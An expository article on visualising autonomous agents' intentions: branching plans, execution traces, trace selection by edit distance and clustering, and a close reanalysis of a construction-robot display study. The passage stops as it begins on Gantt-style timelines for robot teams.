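# Showing people what an autonomous agent intends: visual displays of plans and execution traces

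## What an agent's intention is and why a large plan hides it

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions while it carries out a task. Examples include construction robots, game-playing programs, and language models that work through a job by calling software tools and reading the results. People who approve, supervise or work beside an agent need to know what it is going to do. The agent's plan is usually stored in a form meant for the machine, so researchers in planning, robotics and human-computer interaction have built visual displays of it, from drawings of a whole plan to animations of a single run.

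A typical user of such a display is a supervisor on a building site. A robot at the gate has to deliver a wall block to the far side of a yard that may contain rubble. The supervisor can let the robot go or hold it back, and wants to know what it intends. That can mean several things, and the supervisor can know one of them without knowing the others.

### Next action, goal and reason

Suppose the screen beside the robot reads "clear square A". The supervisor now knows the next action but not the goal, because a robot that was tidying the yard would clear square A too. If a colleague explains that the block has to reach the site, the supervisor knows the goal as well, but may still wonder why the robot is digging a way across the yard when a gravel road runs round it and never has rubble on it. The robot is digging because the road takes four times as long. A supervisor who had heard only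 the goal would not know whether to look for the robot in the yard or on the road.

From here on, intention means what an agent is set to do or achieve, in one of three senses: its next action, its goal, or its reason for an action. Philosophers use a similar but not identical division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) starts with intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action, then describes a long dispute over what unites them and whether intention is a mental state. Designers of displays don't need to settle that dispute, because saying that the robot is set to clear square A just means that its program will issue that command next unless something changes.

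In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) call a robot's behaviour predictable if someone who knows the task and the surroundings can anticipate the motion, and legible if the motion reveals the goal. In one of their examples, an observer may be unable to tell whether an assistive arm holding a cup will hand it over or set it down. Predictability depends on P(motion | goal), how closely the motion matches what the observer would expect for a known goal. Legibility depends on P(goal | motion so far), the probability the observer gives to the true goal after seeing part of the motion, and the legibility score gives more weight to early moments.

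Doing what people expect can conflict with making the goal clear. When an arm reaches for one of two adjacent objects, people expect the efficient straight path, but that path leaves the target ambiguous. A path that curves away from the other object early is less efficient but reveals the target sooner, as *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. A run of correct predictions also doesn't prove that the observer has the goal right. *Explicability?* (2018), which compares these notions, includes the case of an agent that achieves the expected goal while doing something else.

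Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether knowing an agent's next action helps people identify its goal. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman for different rewards: eating dots, hunting ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred participants looked at game situations with an explanation attached and picked the agent's goal from the four. When the explanation was a sentence stating the agent's next action, they picked correctly 28.7% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A single move is weak evidence of a goal because agents with different goals will often make the same move in the same situation. The result therefore has little bearing on displays that cover a longer series of actions, but it suggests that a "next step" label alone may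 not tell people what an agent is trying to achieve.

Reasons also need separate treatment. In the user study of *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020), people understood an action better when they saw its justification beside it than when they saw the action alone. An action usually has more than one true justification. In *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) give the example of a boy who opens a window. We can say he opened it because he believed someone was outside, or because he wanted to see who it was. Similarly, "there is rubble on A" and "the block has to reach the site" both explain why the robot is clearing the square. Only the reason about the rubble is useful to a supervisor who already knows the goal.

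### A robot crossing a yard

A plan is a set of actions worked out in advance to reach a goal. In the standard notation, each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which are what it changes. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) sets out this notation in full. In this example, the yard consists of the gate, square A, square B and the building site, in a row. The robot carries the block on its back and shifts rubble with an arm.

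| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Load block | Robot and block are at the gate | Block is on the robot |
| Check A | Robot is next to A | None on the ground; the robot observes whether A holds rubble |
| Clear A | Robot is next to A; A holds rubble | A is free of rubble |
| Move to A | Robot is next to A; A is free of rubble | Robot is on A |
| Place block | Robot is at the site; block is on the robot | Block is at the site |

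Square B has the same three actions as A, and a final move takes the robot from B onto the site, which is always free. The goal is "block is at the site". A goal normally specifies only the facts that matter, so this one leaves the robot's final position open.

Clearing A makes A free of rubble, and moving to A requires A to be free of rubble. When the effect of one action is a precondition of another, the connection between them is called a causal link. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues) reports that causal links have been widely used to justify what a single action contributes to a plan. Some links are short, while others span nearly the whole plan. For example, loading the block at the gate supports placing it at the site, and the whole crossing happens in between.

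Because the robot has no reliable map of the rubble, its plan has to include checks and can't be a plain sequence of steps. "Check A" is a sensing action, a step at which the agent observes an unknown fact and uses it to choose a branch. A branching plan has a different continuation for each thing the agent may observe. *Planning for Contingencies* gives an everyday example, a driver's advice to take one avenue and switch to another if the first is blocked.

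*Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (Brafman and Shani, 2014) defines such a plan as a tree. Each point in the tree is labelled with an action, and each line between points with an observation. The agent takes the action at the root, makes its observation, follows the matching line and repeats. The paper assumes that actions and observations involve no chance, so each possible starting condition of the world determines exactly one path through the tree. That path, the sequence of steps from start to finish, is an execution trace. The term also covers the record of an actual run, which *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) describes as a set of observation-action pairs. The yard has four possible starting conditions (rubble on both squares, on A only, on B only, or on neither), so its plan has four traces, the shortest with seven steps and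 the longest with nine.

Some agents follow a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation, instead of a plan that lists future steps.

### Why size defeats the reader

The robot delivers its block in at most nine steps, but a drawing of the full tree for the yard needs 21 boxes. Everything that comes after a check has to appear under both outcomes, so "Place block" appears four times.

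Each additional square that may hold rubble can double the number of traces. A branching plan with n independent yes-or-no unknowns has up to 2^n traces. Ten squares give up to 1,024 traces, in a tree of 6,141 boxes, although no single run would take more than 33 steps. If an animation of one trace lasts 30 seconds, playing all 1,024 takes about eight and a half hours. Twenty squares can give more than a million traces, and their animations would take almost a year to play without a break.

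The number of traces depends on where the plan branches. *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (2012) distinguishes a balanced plan, which may branch k times on every path, from a linear plan, which has a main line with simple branches that don't branch again. A balanced plan with two outcomes at each branch has 2^k traces, and a linear one has k + 1. In the same yard, with the same ten unknown squares, a robot that turned back and took the gravel road at the first sign of rubble would have only 11 traces, and a supervisor could watch them all in under six minutes.

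Planning programs struggle with this growth too. Brafman and Shani point out that the tree can grow exponentially with the number of facts in the problem description, which makes a complete tree infeasible for even moderately complex problems. Their own planner therefore never builds one. It picks one possible state of the world, plans as if every observation will agree with that state, and plans again when a sensing action contradicts it. When the supervisor at the gate has to decide, the full tree may not exist, and a display can show only one continuation that depends on a guess about the ground.

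Even a plan without branches may run to hundreds or thousands of steps, and Baier and colleagues note that communicating one is not trivial. Part of the difficulty is that an action can serve a purpose that only becomes clear much later in the plan. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon, while the load was light, because demand at the evening peak would be too high for the network to change its configuration. An operator who looked only at the afternoon's steps would have seen no reason for the reversal.

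### Forced steps, chosen steps and unfamiliar symbols

Even the nine-step trace for the yard is easy to misread. It begins with load block, check A, clear A, move to A. The agent has to clear A before moving there because of the causal link between the two steps. It happens to load the block before checking A, but the opposite order would work just as well. The planner chose to cross the yard because the road is longer. The trace does not show these differences. Porteous, Lindsay and Charles (2023), in *Communicating Agent Intentions for Human-Agent Decision Making under Uncertainty*, observe that a plan contains the balance between "dependency, constraint and choice" only implicitly.

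To tell whether a step was forced or chosen, the supervisor has to compare the plan with alternatives that aren't shown. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a method that restricts the problem based on the user's question, for example by ruling out an action, then plans again and shows the two plans side by side with the differences marked. If the supervisor forbids the robot to clear rubble and there is rubble on A, the new plan goes by the road, so clearing was a choice and the supervisor can see what the alternative would require. If the supervisor forbids it to load the block, no plan exists, so loading was necessary. People in the user study wanted deeper explanations of the differences than this comparison gave them, and a list of differences leaves out the causal links.

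Fox and colleagues suggest a related procedure, in which a person inserts their own action and the planner continues from there. They warn that the planner may simply undo the action and return to its original plan, in which case the person learns little beyond how much worse the detour makes the plan.

The planner's symbols are a separate obstacle, because practitioners know the work the agent does but not necessarily how it plans. In the branching plan that Porteous and colleagues used for their shipbuilding study, a typical step reads "MOVE l-1-0-5", whereas a foreman would talk about the soft ground by the gate. Fox and colleagues call for presenting planning notation to users in something closer to natural language. A lookup table would mostly solve the problem for this label, since it stands for a place. Sreedharan and colleagues raise harder cases. An explanation needs a vocabulary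 that person and machine share, but systems that learn from data develop internal representations that may not translate directly into any human term.

### What a display can show, and when

No one will watch 1,024 animations before letting a robot through a gate, so the display's designer has to decide what to leave out.

Drawing the whole plan gives the supervisor a picture with 6,141 boxes. The picture shows that the plan is large and which parts run longest, but it shows very little about any particular run.

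Grouping can make the picture much smaller. In the yard, both outcomes of "check A" lead to a robot standing on a clear square, so the two branches can rejoin: check, clear if necessary, move. This reduces the ten-square plan from 6,141 boxes to 33 while still showing every possible action. Branches can rejoin only if they lead to the same situation. If clearing rubble drained the battery so far that the robot had to go back and charge, the branches would have to stay separate and the drawing would grow again. Designers can also put several steps under one heading, such as "cross the yard", or sort similar traces into families, but both methods lose detail.

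Selection means showing a few traces in full and dropping the rest. The supervisor might see the run with no rubble, the run with rubble everywhere and the run the planner currently assumes. That is a manageable number, but it doesn't show how probable each run is. The branching plans of Porteous and colleagues attach no likelihoods to their traces, so a selection from them shows only which runs are possible.

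An animation of one trace is the most concrete option, since it shows the robot, the ground and the rubble, but it is also the furthest from the plan. Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish a behaviour, which is one observed run, from a plan, which is better thought of as a set of constraints that many behaviours could satisfy. Someone who watches a robot roll over clean ground has seen one behaviour. Unless the animation marks when the robot checks, they have no cue that it might have done anything else.

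These options combine freely, and each can come before, during or after the run. Before the run the supervisor can still refuse permission, but the number of open possibilities is largest. Porteous and colleagues think a preview suits high-risk work, where a person must understand the whole plan before anything moves, and that slower work leaves room to spread the information through the run. The tree shrinks as the run goes on. Once the robot has checked three of its ten squares, at most 128 traces remain, or 64 minutes of animation, which is still far too much to watch while the robot waits. After the run only one trace is left, and a person can study it at leisure to find out what went wrong or to decide about the next job, but it is too late to approve this one. Baier and colleagues list when to communicate an explanation as one of the field's open problems.

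### Testing whether people understand

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, separates subjective understanding, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, from objective understanding, which they must test with a task. For displays of intention, the tasks follow from the three senses. Researchers can stop the run and ask people to predict the next action, or ask them to name the goal. Reasons are harder to test directly, but a person who can find a faulty step in a plan, or change the plan to meet a new requirement, probably has some grasp of why the steps are there. The planning tool in Eifler and Hoffmann's *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) supports this kind of correction by letting users ask why the current plan lacks a property they want and refine it step by step. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*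 (2021) lists similar tests for AI systems in general, including forward simulation (predicting what the system will do), counterfactual simulation (predicting what it would do if the input were different) and error detection.

A good score on one test does not guarantee a good score on another. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations* (2025) reports results from all three tests for a system that makes recommendations to groups. People did best at detecting errors and found counterfactual questions hard. Without an explanation to read, they took an average of 113 seconds on a counterfactual question and 37 seconds on an error question. Some of the gap in accuracy comes from the format, because the error questions had two possible answers and the others had at least four. Any percentage for predicted actions calls for the same caution. Right after the robot checks square A, it can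 only clear or move, so a random guess between them would be right half the time.

Reported confidence is a separate measure from accuracy. In the Ms. Pacman experiment, among people who had read a sentence about the agent's next action, those who said they were more confident were right less often. Towers and colleagues found that ratings of how easy an explanation was to understand did not track accuracy either. In the shipbuilding study by Porteous and colleagues, which measured confidence and accuracy separately, the most confident group was not the most accurate. People can also underestimate their understanding. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites students who learned more in active lectures than in passive ones but felt that they had learned less, and argues for measuring perceived and objective predictability side by side. Confidence is worth measuring because it affects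 what the supervisor does at the gate. A supervisor who is wrongly sure of the robot's plan will approve it, and one who understands the plan but doubts that understanding may delay a robot that was doing exactly what they expected.

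## A construction robot with a branching plan

Porteous and colleagues built their display for a robot with the same problem as the one in the yard. It moves over a grid of squares, clears rubble, drives round rocks and builds walls, and it doesn't know beforehand where the rubble and rocks are. The intended use is shipbuilding, where construction robots would work in areas with limited access, although the site on the screen is virtual. The viewer sees a drawing of the complete plan, with every run the robot might make, and 3D animations of a few of those runs. A program chooses which runs to animate, and much of what the viewer learns about the plan depends on that choice.

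### An optimistic plan

The planner, K-Replanner, uses a method that Bonet and Geffner published in 2011 in *Planning under Partial Observability by Classical Replanning*. The method turns each unknown fact into a choice for the planner.

In the yard, the robot can't move to square A until it knows that A is free of rubble. The method adds two actions, in effect "assume A is free" and "assume A holds rubble", which Bonet and Geffner call assumptions. Both require the robot to be next to A without knowing its state, and after either one the planner treats the assumed state as known. An ordinary planner, which can't handle uncertainty, can then find a plain sequence of steps to the goal. It will normally assume that A is free, because assuming rubble adds a clearing step. For the two-square yard, the result is load block, check A, move to A, check B, move to B, move to the site, place block.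 Porteous and colleagues call this kind of sequence the optimistic plan.

Like Brafman and Shani's planner, K-Replanner makes a new plan when an observation contradicts an assumption. If A turns out to hold rubble, the new plan begins with "clear A".

The planner assumes whatever makes the goal easy to reach, so the optimistic plan is not a forecast. It would assume clear ground even in a yard that had been full of rubble every day for a month. Bonet and Geffner also warn that optimism is a poor strategy when the robot can't back up. If a robot drives down a ramp too steep to climb, on the assumption that the bottom is clear, and finds it blocked, planning again won't help. Their proof that the method always reaches the goal covers only problems without such traps, and construction could create one, since a finished wall may block the way back.

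Even so, Porteous and colleagues build their display around the optimistic plan, because the planner works from it. The other traces are runs the robot might end up making, but the planner isn't aiming for any of them. The optimistic plan shows which action the robot intends to take next, as long as the ground matches what the plan assumes.

### From one plan to the whole tree

Bonet and Geffner designed their method to avoid computing a full tree. In one of their test problems, 18 coloured balls are hidden on a grid of 81 squares, which allows more than 10^45 starting conditions. But Porteous and colleagues want the full tree so that the viewer can see how much the plan contains. They extend K-Replanner with a procedure from *Computing Contingent Plans Using Online Replanning* (Komarnitsky and Shani, 2016).

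The procedure follows the optimistic plan to its first sensing action and creates a branch for each possible observation. It then plans onward from each branch, splitting again at each sensing action, until every branch reaches the goal. Komarnitsky and Shani call the planner once at the start and once after every possible observation, which takes seven calls for the two-square yard and 2,047 for ten squares. A robot that plans as it goes needs at most 11 calls to cross the ten-square yard once.

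Komarnitsky and Shani also reduce this work by reusing finished pieces of the plan. When the program reaches a new point in the tree, it looks for a finished piece that would work there too. The facts that the piece relies on must be known at the new point, the facts that it discovers must still be unknown, and any conclusions that it draws from observations must still follow. If so, the program links to that piece, and the tree becomes a graph whose branches rejoin. The method requires hidden facts to stay fixed during the run, so it doesn't cover a robot that clears away the rubble it finds. *Computing Contingent Plan Graphs using Online Planning* (2022) extends the approach to actions with uncertain outcomes. Porteous and colleagues draw the tree without rejoining any branches.

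For a tree too large to compute, they suggest limiting the number of branching points and showing only the part of the plan within that limit. They didn't test this.

### A drawing with the start at the centre

The drawing starts with the first action in the middle and branches outwards. Each box contains an action or a sensing question, such as "Rubble at l-1-0-5?", and the lines leaving a question are labelled true and false. Boxes further from the centre come later in the run, so long runs extend further out and are easy to spot. Actions that achieve part of the goal, such as building a section of wall, have a thick border. The text in each box is short, and pointing at the box shows a fuller description.

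Porteous and colleagues adapted the layout from a tool that draws the situations a planner can reach while it searches for a plan. A fork in that tool marks a choice between actions, whereas a fork in the robot's tree marks something the robot will find out, which neither the robot nor the supervisor can choose.

A circle gives the outer branches more room than a tree drawn down a page, but the room grows much more slowly than the number of branches. If the 1,024 final boxes of the ten-square plan were each a centimetre wide, a ring of them side by side would be more than three metres across. The tree in the study is also far too dense to read at the size of a page. Porteous and colleagues use it to show how many alternatives there are and how complicated they get, and don't expect anyone to learn the individual traces from it. They draw coloured lines over it to mark the traces that the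 viewer will see as animations.

In *An Interface for Communicating Branching Plans for Human-Agent Decision Making* (2021), Porteous, Lindsay and Charles describe a demonstration in which people could zoom and pan around the tree, pick a branch and play it.

### Choosing which traces to show

To pick typical traces, the program measures how much two traces differ by their Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. People usually use it to compare words letter by letter. Here each action counts as one letter, and the same action at a different place counts as a different letter, so "clear A" differs from "clear B" as much as it differs from "load block".

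A construction robot's plan might have four traces: abg, axbg, cdg and cydg. Actions a and b take the robot round a rock on the left, and c and d take it round on the right. Action x clears rubble from the left-hand route, y does the same on the right, and g builds the wall. Inserting x turns abg into axbg, so those two traces are one edit apart. Turning abg into cdg takes two replacements, and turning axbg into cydg takes three, because only the final g matches.

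| | abg | axbg | cdg | cydg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abg | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| axbg | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| cdg | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| cydg | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The program then groups the traces using a method called k-medoids. The designer sets k, the number of groups, and the program looks for k representative traces, or medoids, that minimize the total distance from every other trace to its nearest medoid. With k = 2, choosing abg and cdg gives a total of 2, because axbg is 1 from abg and cydg is 1 from cdg. Choosing abg and axbg gives a total of 5, because both right-hand traces are far from either medoid. The program therefore puts the left-hand traces in one group and the right-hand traces in the other, and shows the viewer one trace from each.

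Which run it shows from each group is arbitrary. The medoids axbg and cydg also give a total of 2, as do the two mixed pairs. The software's tie-breaking rule, which nobody chose, could lead the viewer to see two runs in which the robot clears rubble or two in which it never meets any. Larger groups will produce fewer exact ties.

The silhouette score helps set k. For each trace, p is its average distance to the other traces in its group, and q is its average distance to the traces in the nearest other group. The trace's score is (q − p) / max(p, q). It is close to 1 when the trace fits its group well, around 0 when the trace could belong to either group, and negative when the trace would fit the other group better.

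| Trace | p | q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| abg | 1 | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| axbg | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| cdg | 1 | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| cydg | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |

The average is about 0.63. Splitting one of the pairs to make three groups lowers it to about 0.29, because a trace alone in its group scores 0 by convention, so two groups are better. The score has no meaning for a single group, so Porteous and colleagues first test whether to divide the traces at all.

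The traces from the two-square yard don't divide as neatly. The four traces differ only in whether the robot clears A and whether it clears B, so the distance between two traces is the number of squares where they differ. The best division into two groups scores 0.33, and dividing by the state of A works as well as dividing by the state of B. When each obstacle in a plan has only a small, separate effect, the traces have no natural groups, though k-medoids will still return some. A rock that forces a detour changes many steps at once, so plans with rocks are likely to give clearer groups.

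The method also needs the finished tree, and it compares every pair of traces. Ten uncertain squares require about 524,000 comparisons, which is easy for a computer, but twenty require about 550 billion.

### What the edit distance ignores

Porteous and colleagues compare only actions, leaving out sensor readings, which they say can be irrelevant. This makes sense when a reading doesn't affect what the robot does. But their distance measure also ignores how likely and how dangerous a trace is, and a supervisor would care about both.

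If each of the ten squares in the yard independently had a one-in-ten chance of holding rubble, the run with no rubble would happen about 35% of the time, and the run with rubble on every square about once in ten billion times. The grouping counts each as one trace. The plan doesn't include likelihoods, so Porteous and colleagues treat every run as equally likely. A site manager could probably supply rough odds for most squares, but the method has no way to use them.

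Dangerous steps are harder to handle. In the four-trace example, suppose that x means driving under a loaded crane instead of clearing rubble. The distance between abg and axbg is still 1, so the viewer may well see only abg. Porteous and colleagues suggest that the right number of traces could depend on how serious a mistake would be. A larger k makes the crane more likely to appear but doesn't guarantee it. A medoid is a central member of its group, so the method tends to pass over unusual runs, including ones the supervisor may need to see.

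One remedy would be to give some edits more weight. If adding, removing or replacing x counted as 5 and every other edit still counted as 1, axbg would be 5 away from abg and 7 away from each of the other two. With k = 2, the program would then show axbg by itself and cdg to represent the other three. The viewer would see the crane, but would no longer see the left-hand route without it. Someone would also have to choose the weight for x. Porteous and colleagues mention earlier work in which a distance tailored to the domain was particularly effective at finding diverse plans, and they say that their display would accept traces from any method that returns a diverse set. Methods that choose moments by their importance would be harder to use here, because they compare the expected rewards of different actions, which this planner doesn't compute.

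### Simulated runs and real runs

The viewer sees each chosen trace as an animation in a virtual building site, made with the game engine Unity. Half the screen shows the site from directly above, and the other half shows it at an angle. A row of icons along the bottom lists the actions of the trace. Each icon is grey until its action begins, yellow while the action plays, and green afterwards.

The same animations serve for previews and for the real run, so viewers need a way to tell the two apart. The robot and its actions appear as a turquoise wireframe in a preview, which Porteous and colleagues call a simulation, and as solid grey in the real run, or execution. Every simulation has to assume whether there is rubble on a square, because the animation must show the robot either finding it or not.

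The display also shows what the robot doesn't know by putting a question mark on each square that may hold rubble or a rock. When the robot senses the square, the display replaces the question mark with the object, or with a red cross if nothing is there. The question marks show where the run could have gone differently.

In the demonstration, people could pause a run, rewind it and restart it from another point. A version for a virtual-reality headset showed the row of icons at the top of the wearer's view.

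### The study

Porteous and colleagues tested the display on a single planning problem. During the real run, the ground differed four times from what the optimistic plan assumed, and they call each of these moments a breakpoint. They recruited 24 native English speakers, assigned them at random to three groups, and ran the study as an online questionnaire with videos.

The Baseline group saw a simulation of the optimistic plan, then the real run up to the first breakpoint. They then saw a new optimistic plan from that position, followed by more of the real run, and so on to the end. The Upfront group first saw the drawing of the whole tree and simulations of ten diverse traces, then the same material as the Baseline group. The Interleaved group also saw the tree, but saw two diverse traces before each stretch of the run. Four breakpoints divided the run into five stretches, so this group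 also saw ten diverse traces in all.

At each breakpoint people chose the robot's next action from a list. They also rated, from 0 to 5, how confident they were and whether they had received enough information to anticipate the robot's steps. At the end they had to identify its overall goal.

| | Baseline | Upfront | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing of the tree | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diverse traces | None | 10 at the start | 2 before each stretch |
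| Simulations in total | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Next action correct, breakpoint 1 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 62.5% |
| Breakpoint 2 | 60.0% | 77.8% | 62.5% |
| Breakpoint 3 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 87.5% |
| Breakpoint 4 | 80.0% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| Next action correct, average | 62.5% | 61.1% | 75.0% |
| Confidence, average | 2.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Final goal correct | 60.0% | 66.7% | 75.0% |

Porteous and colleagues conclude that seeing typical traces helps people understand what the agent intends, and that the Interleaved order works best. The averages are consistent with both conclusions, but the evidence is weak.

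The first difficulty is that the percentages don't fit 24 people. The Upfront figures are all multiples of one ninth, the Interleaved figures of one eighth and the Baseline figures of one tenth, which suggests groups of nine, eight and ten, or 27 people in total. If so, six people in every group identified the goal, and the percentages differ only because the group sizes do. For the next action, the Baseline group gave 25 right answers out of 40, the Upfront group 22 out of 36 and the Interleaved group 24 out of 32. Four fewer right answers would have brought the Interleaved group down to the Baseline average.

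The paper reports no significance test. The widest gap between any two groups is at the third breakpoint, where three of nine Upfront viewers and seven of eight Interleaved viewers were right. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small groups, gives p = 0.05 for those counts. That would be borderline for a single comparison, but this one was picked because it is the largest of twelve (three pairs of groups at four breakpoints).

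The design also can't show which part of the display helped. The Baseline group saw neither the tree nor the diverse traces, so any advantage of the other groups could come from either. A group that saw only the tree, or only the traces, would have separated their effects. The paper doesn't describe the participants as shipbuilders, either. Someone who clears ground for a living might predict the robot's next move without any display, or might be more confused than a novice when the robot works in an unfamiliar order.

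### An earlier version with a different winner

Two years earlier, Porteous, Lindsay and Charles (2021) presented what appears to be the same study at a workshop, under the title *Communicating Branching Plans for Human-Agent Decision Making*. The workshop paper also describes 24 native English speakers, one problem, four breakpoints and the same three groups, and adds that the participants were not experts in planning. Its percentages all fit groups of eight, which do add up to 24, and the Baseline group came first.

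| Right answers at breakpoints 1 to 4 | Baseline | Upfront | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5, 6, 6, 8 of 8 | 5, 6, 2, 5 of 8 | 5, 5, 7, 7 of 8 |
| 2021 average | 78% | 56% | 75% |
| 2023 | 5, 6, 6, 8 of 10 | 6, 7, 3, 6 of 9 | 5, 5, 7, 7 of 8 |
| 2023 average | 62.5% | 61.1% | 75.0% |

The Interleaved results are the same in 2023 as in 2021. The Upfront results look as if one more person had joined and answered all four questions correctly. The Baseline group has as many right answers as before, but out of ten people instead of eight, and this alone moves it from first place to a distant second. Its average confidence ratings are also each four-fifths of the 2021 figure, to within rounding, as if two people had joined and scored zero every time.

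Neither paper explains the difference. A division error can't fully explain it, because the Baseline group's end-of-study ratings also rose between the two versions. The figures would fit if two extra people left the breakpoint questions blank and their blanks were counted as zeros, but that is a guess. If it is right, the fairer comparison uses the original eight people, and those who never saw the tree or an alternative trace predicted the next action about as well as anyone else.

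The two papers also draw different conclusions from the same Interleaved data. In the workshop version, Porteous and colleagues judged that two traces at a time were too few for people to predict the robot's behavior "accurately and confidently", and that the silhouette score might be a poor guide for beginners. The 2023 paper uses the same eight people's results as its evidence that the Interleaved order works best.

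The results for the final question also differed. In 2021, seven of the eight people in both the Upfront and Interleaved groups named the goal correctly, compared with five of eight in the Baseline group. The Interleaved figure fell to six in 2023 although the group was the same size, so either the scoring or the question must have changed. The 2021 results give some support to the idea that the fuller displays help people recognise the goal, but the groups that saw them each had only two more correct answers than the Baseline group.

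### The most confident viewers

In both versions, the Upfront group was by far the most confident and had the lowest average score for the next action. In the 2023 figures, its average confidence rose from 3.4 at the first breakpoint to 3.9 at the second and stayed there, even though only three of the nine viewers were right at the third. Seven of eight Interleaved viewers and six Baseline viewers got that third question right, so it was not especially hard.

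By contrast, the Interleaved group's average confidence fell from 2.8 to 2.1 over the four breakpoints, while its number of right answers rose from five to seven. A supervisor who relied on confidence to decide whom to trust with the robot would have picked the wrong group.

One plausible explanation is that the Upfront viewers judged their understanding by how much they had watched. They had seen 11 simulations before the robot moved, and they gave the highest ratings for having enough information. But when the robot met rubble on a square, they had to remember which simulations had included rubble there and how the robot had responded.

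In the workshop paper, Porteous and colleagues offer another explanation. They think the Upfront viewers understood where the robot was heading, but some misread the wireframe picture of it clearing rubble. At the first breakpoint, every Upfront viewer had the robot's direction right, whereas every wrong answer in the Baseline group had the direction wrong. Some participants also said the animations didn't make clear whether the robot would remove the rubble or pass through it. If so, the drawings explain part of the Upfront group's low score. They can't easily explain all of it, because the Interleaved viewers watched simulations in the same style and did better.

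In the workshop version, some viewers made the opposite error on the goal question. Only three of the eight Baseline viewers said they knew the robot's goal, but five named it correctly. In the Interleaved group, six said they knew it and seven named it correctly.

### When to show the alternatives

The study's most useful comparison is between the Upfront and Interleaved groups, because both saw the tree and the same number of simulations but saw the diverse traces at different times. Over the first two breakpoints, the Upfront group did slightly better, with 13 right answers out of 18 against 10 out of 16. Over the last two, it got only 9 out of 18 right, while the Interleaved group got 14 out of 16. The workshop figures follow the same pattern.

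One would expect this if a preview goes out of date. The Upfront group's ten traces came from the whole tree, and by the third breakpoint the robot had ruled out many of the runs in it. The Interleaved group's two traces came from what was left of the tree, so both were still possible when people saw them. The Interleaved group had also seen its traces more recently.

The Baseline group also improved, from 11 right answers over the first two breakpoints to 14 over the last two, without seeing any diverse traces. Some of the Interleaved group's improvement therefore probably came from watching the robot work. That doesn't explain why the Upfront group got worse. With eight or nine people, one problem and one fixed order of breakpoints, the cause could be something peculiar to that third question.

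The study also changed two things at once, since the Interleaved traces were both later and more relevant. A stricter test would show two groups the same traces from the remaining part of the tree, one group just before the robot reached that part and the other much earlier. The distinction may not matter much to a designer, because a display that waits until the breakpoint has both advantages.

For someone who stays with the robot while it works, the results lean towards showing two or three continuations each time the ground doesn't match the plan, rather than relying on a long preview. The supervisor at the gate has to decide earlier, because waiting for the first breakpoint means letting the robot go. No participant had to approve or refuse a run, or explain why the robot took an action, so we can't tell from the study whether ten animations and a drawing of the tree would help the supervisor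 make a better decision.

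## Timelines for teams of robots

The shipbuilding display dealt with one robot on unknown ground. A team of robots can be hard to follow even when the ground is fully known and the plan has no branches, because several actions happen at once and one robot often has to wait for another.

Suppose two machines cross the yard, a digger to clear the rubble and a carrier to bring the block. Squares A and B both hold rubble, and everyone knows it. Clearing a square takes three minutes, and every other action takes one. The gate and the site have room for both machines, but A and B each have room for only one at a time.

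| Minutes | 0–1 | 1–3 | 3–4 | 4–7 | 7–8 | 8–9 | 9–10 | 10–11 | 11–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digger | Clear A | Clear A | Move to A | Clear B | Move to B | Move to site | | | |
| Carrier | Load block | | | | | Move to A | Move to B | Move to site | Place block |

### What a Gantt chart shows

This table is a rough Gantt chart, a type of schedule that the engineer Henry Gantt popularised in the 1910s. In a proper one, each action is a bar along a time axis. The bar's position shows when the action starts, and its length shows how long it lasts.

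The chart shows the supervisor what each robot will be doing at any minute, which covers intention in the sense of the next action. It shows much less about the other two senses, the goal and the reason. The digger never touches the block, so its row doesn't show the goal it is working towards. The carrier's row has a seven-minute gap because there is rubble on A until minute 3 and the digger is in the way after that, but the row would look the same if the carrier were charging its battery. The chart also doesn't show where the robots are, so the supervisor has to work out from the action names how close they come to each other.

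Designers can add some of this, and many Gantt charts have arrows between bars that depend on each other, though the arrows tangle when there are many bars. The order of the rows matters too. Le Bras, Carreno and colleagues (2020), in *PlanCurves*, note that the classical chart lists activities by time alone, while newer ones group them by robot, resource or location. Gopalakrishnan and Kambhampati (2018), in *TGE-viz*, object that people can't compare two plans drawn this way without reading the individual actions.

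Size is also a problem. *A Literature-based Visualization Task Taxonomy for Gantt Charts* (Sakin and Isaacs, 2024) points out that manufacturing and computing often produce more events than a chart can show legibly or a computer can redraw quickly.

Even so, Gantt charts remain in use, usually alongside other panels. *CoBOS* (2024), a scheduler for a person and a robot who share a job, puts a live Gantt chart above a graph of task dependencies. *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for supervising large fleets and tests it in a simulation with 80 robots and 450 subtasks. Its screen shows Gantt charts for teams and for single robots, next to a map and a graph of task order. The planner assigns only a limited number of tasks at a time so that it can take in new orders, and the charts can't show tasks it hasn't yet assigned.

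### Bending the timelines

Le Bras and colleagues built PlanCurves, a web application, to show where robots come close to each other. It is for supervisors who have to approve the robots' planned movements in hazardous places and who may have information about the site that the planner lacks.

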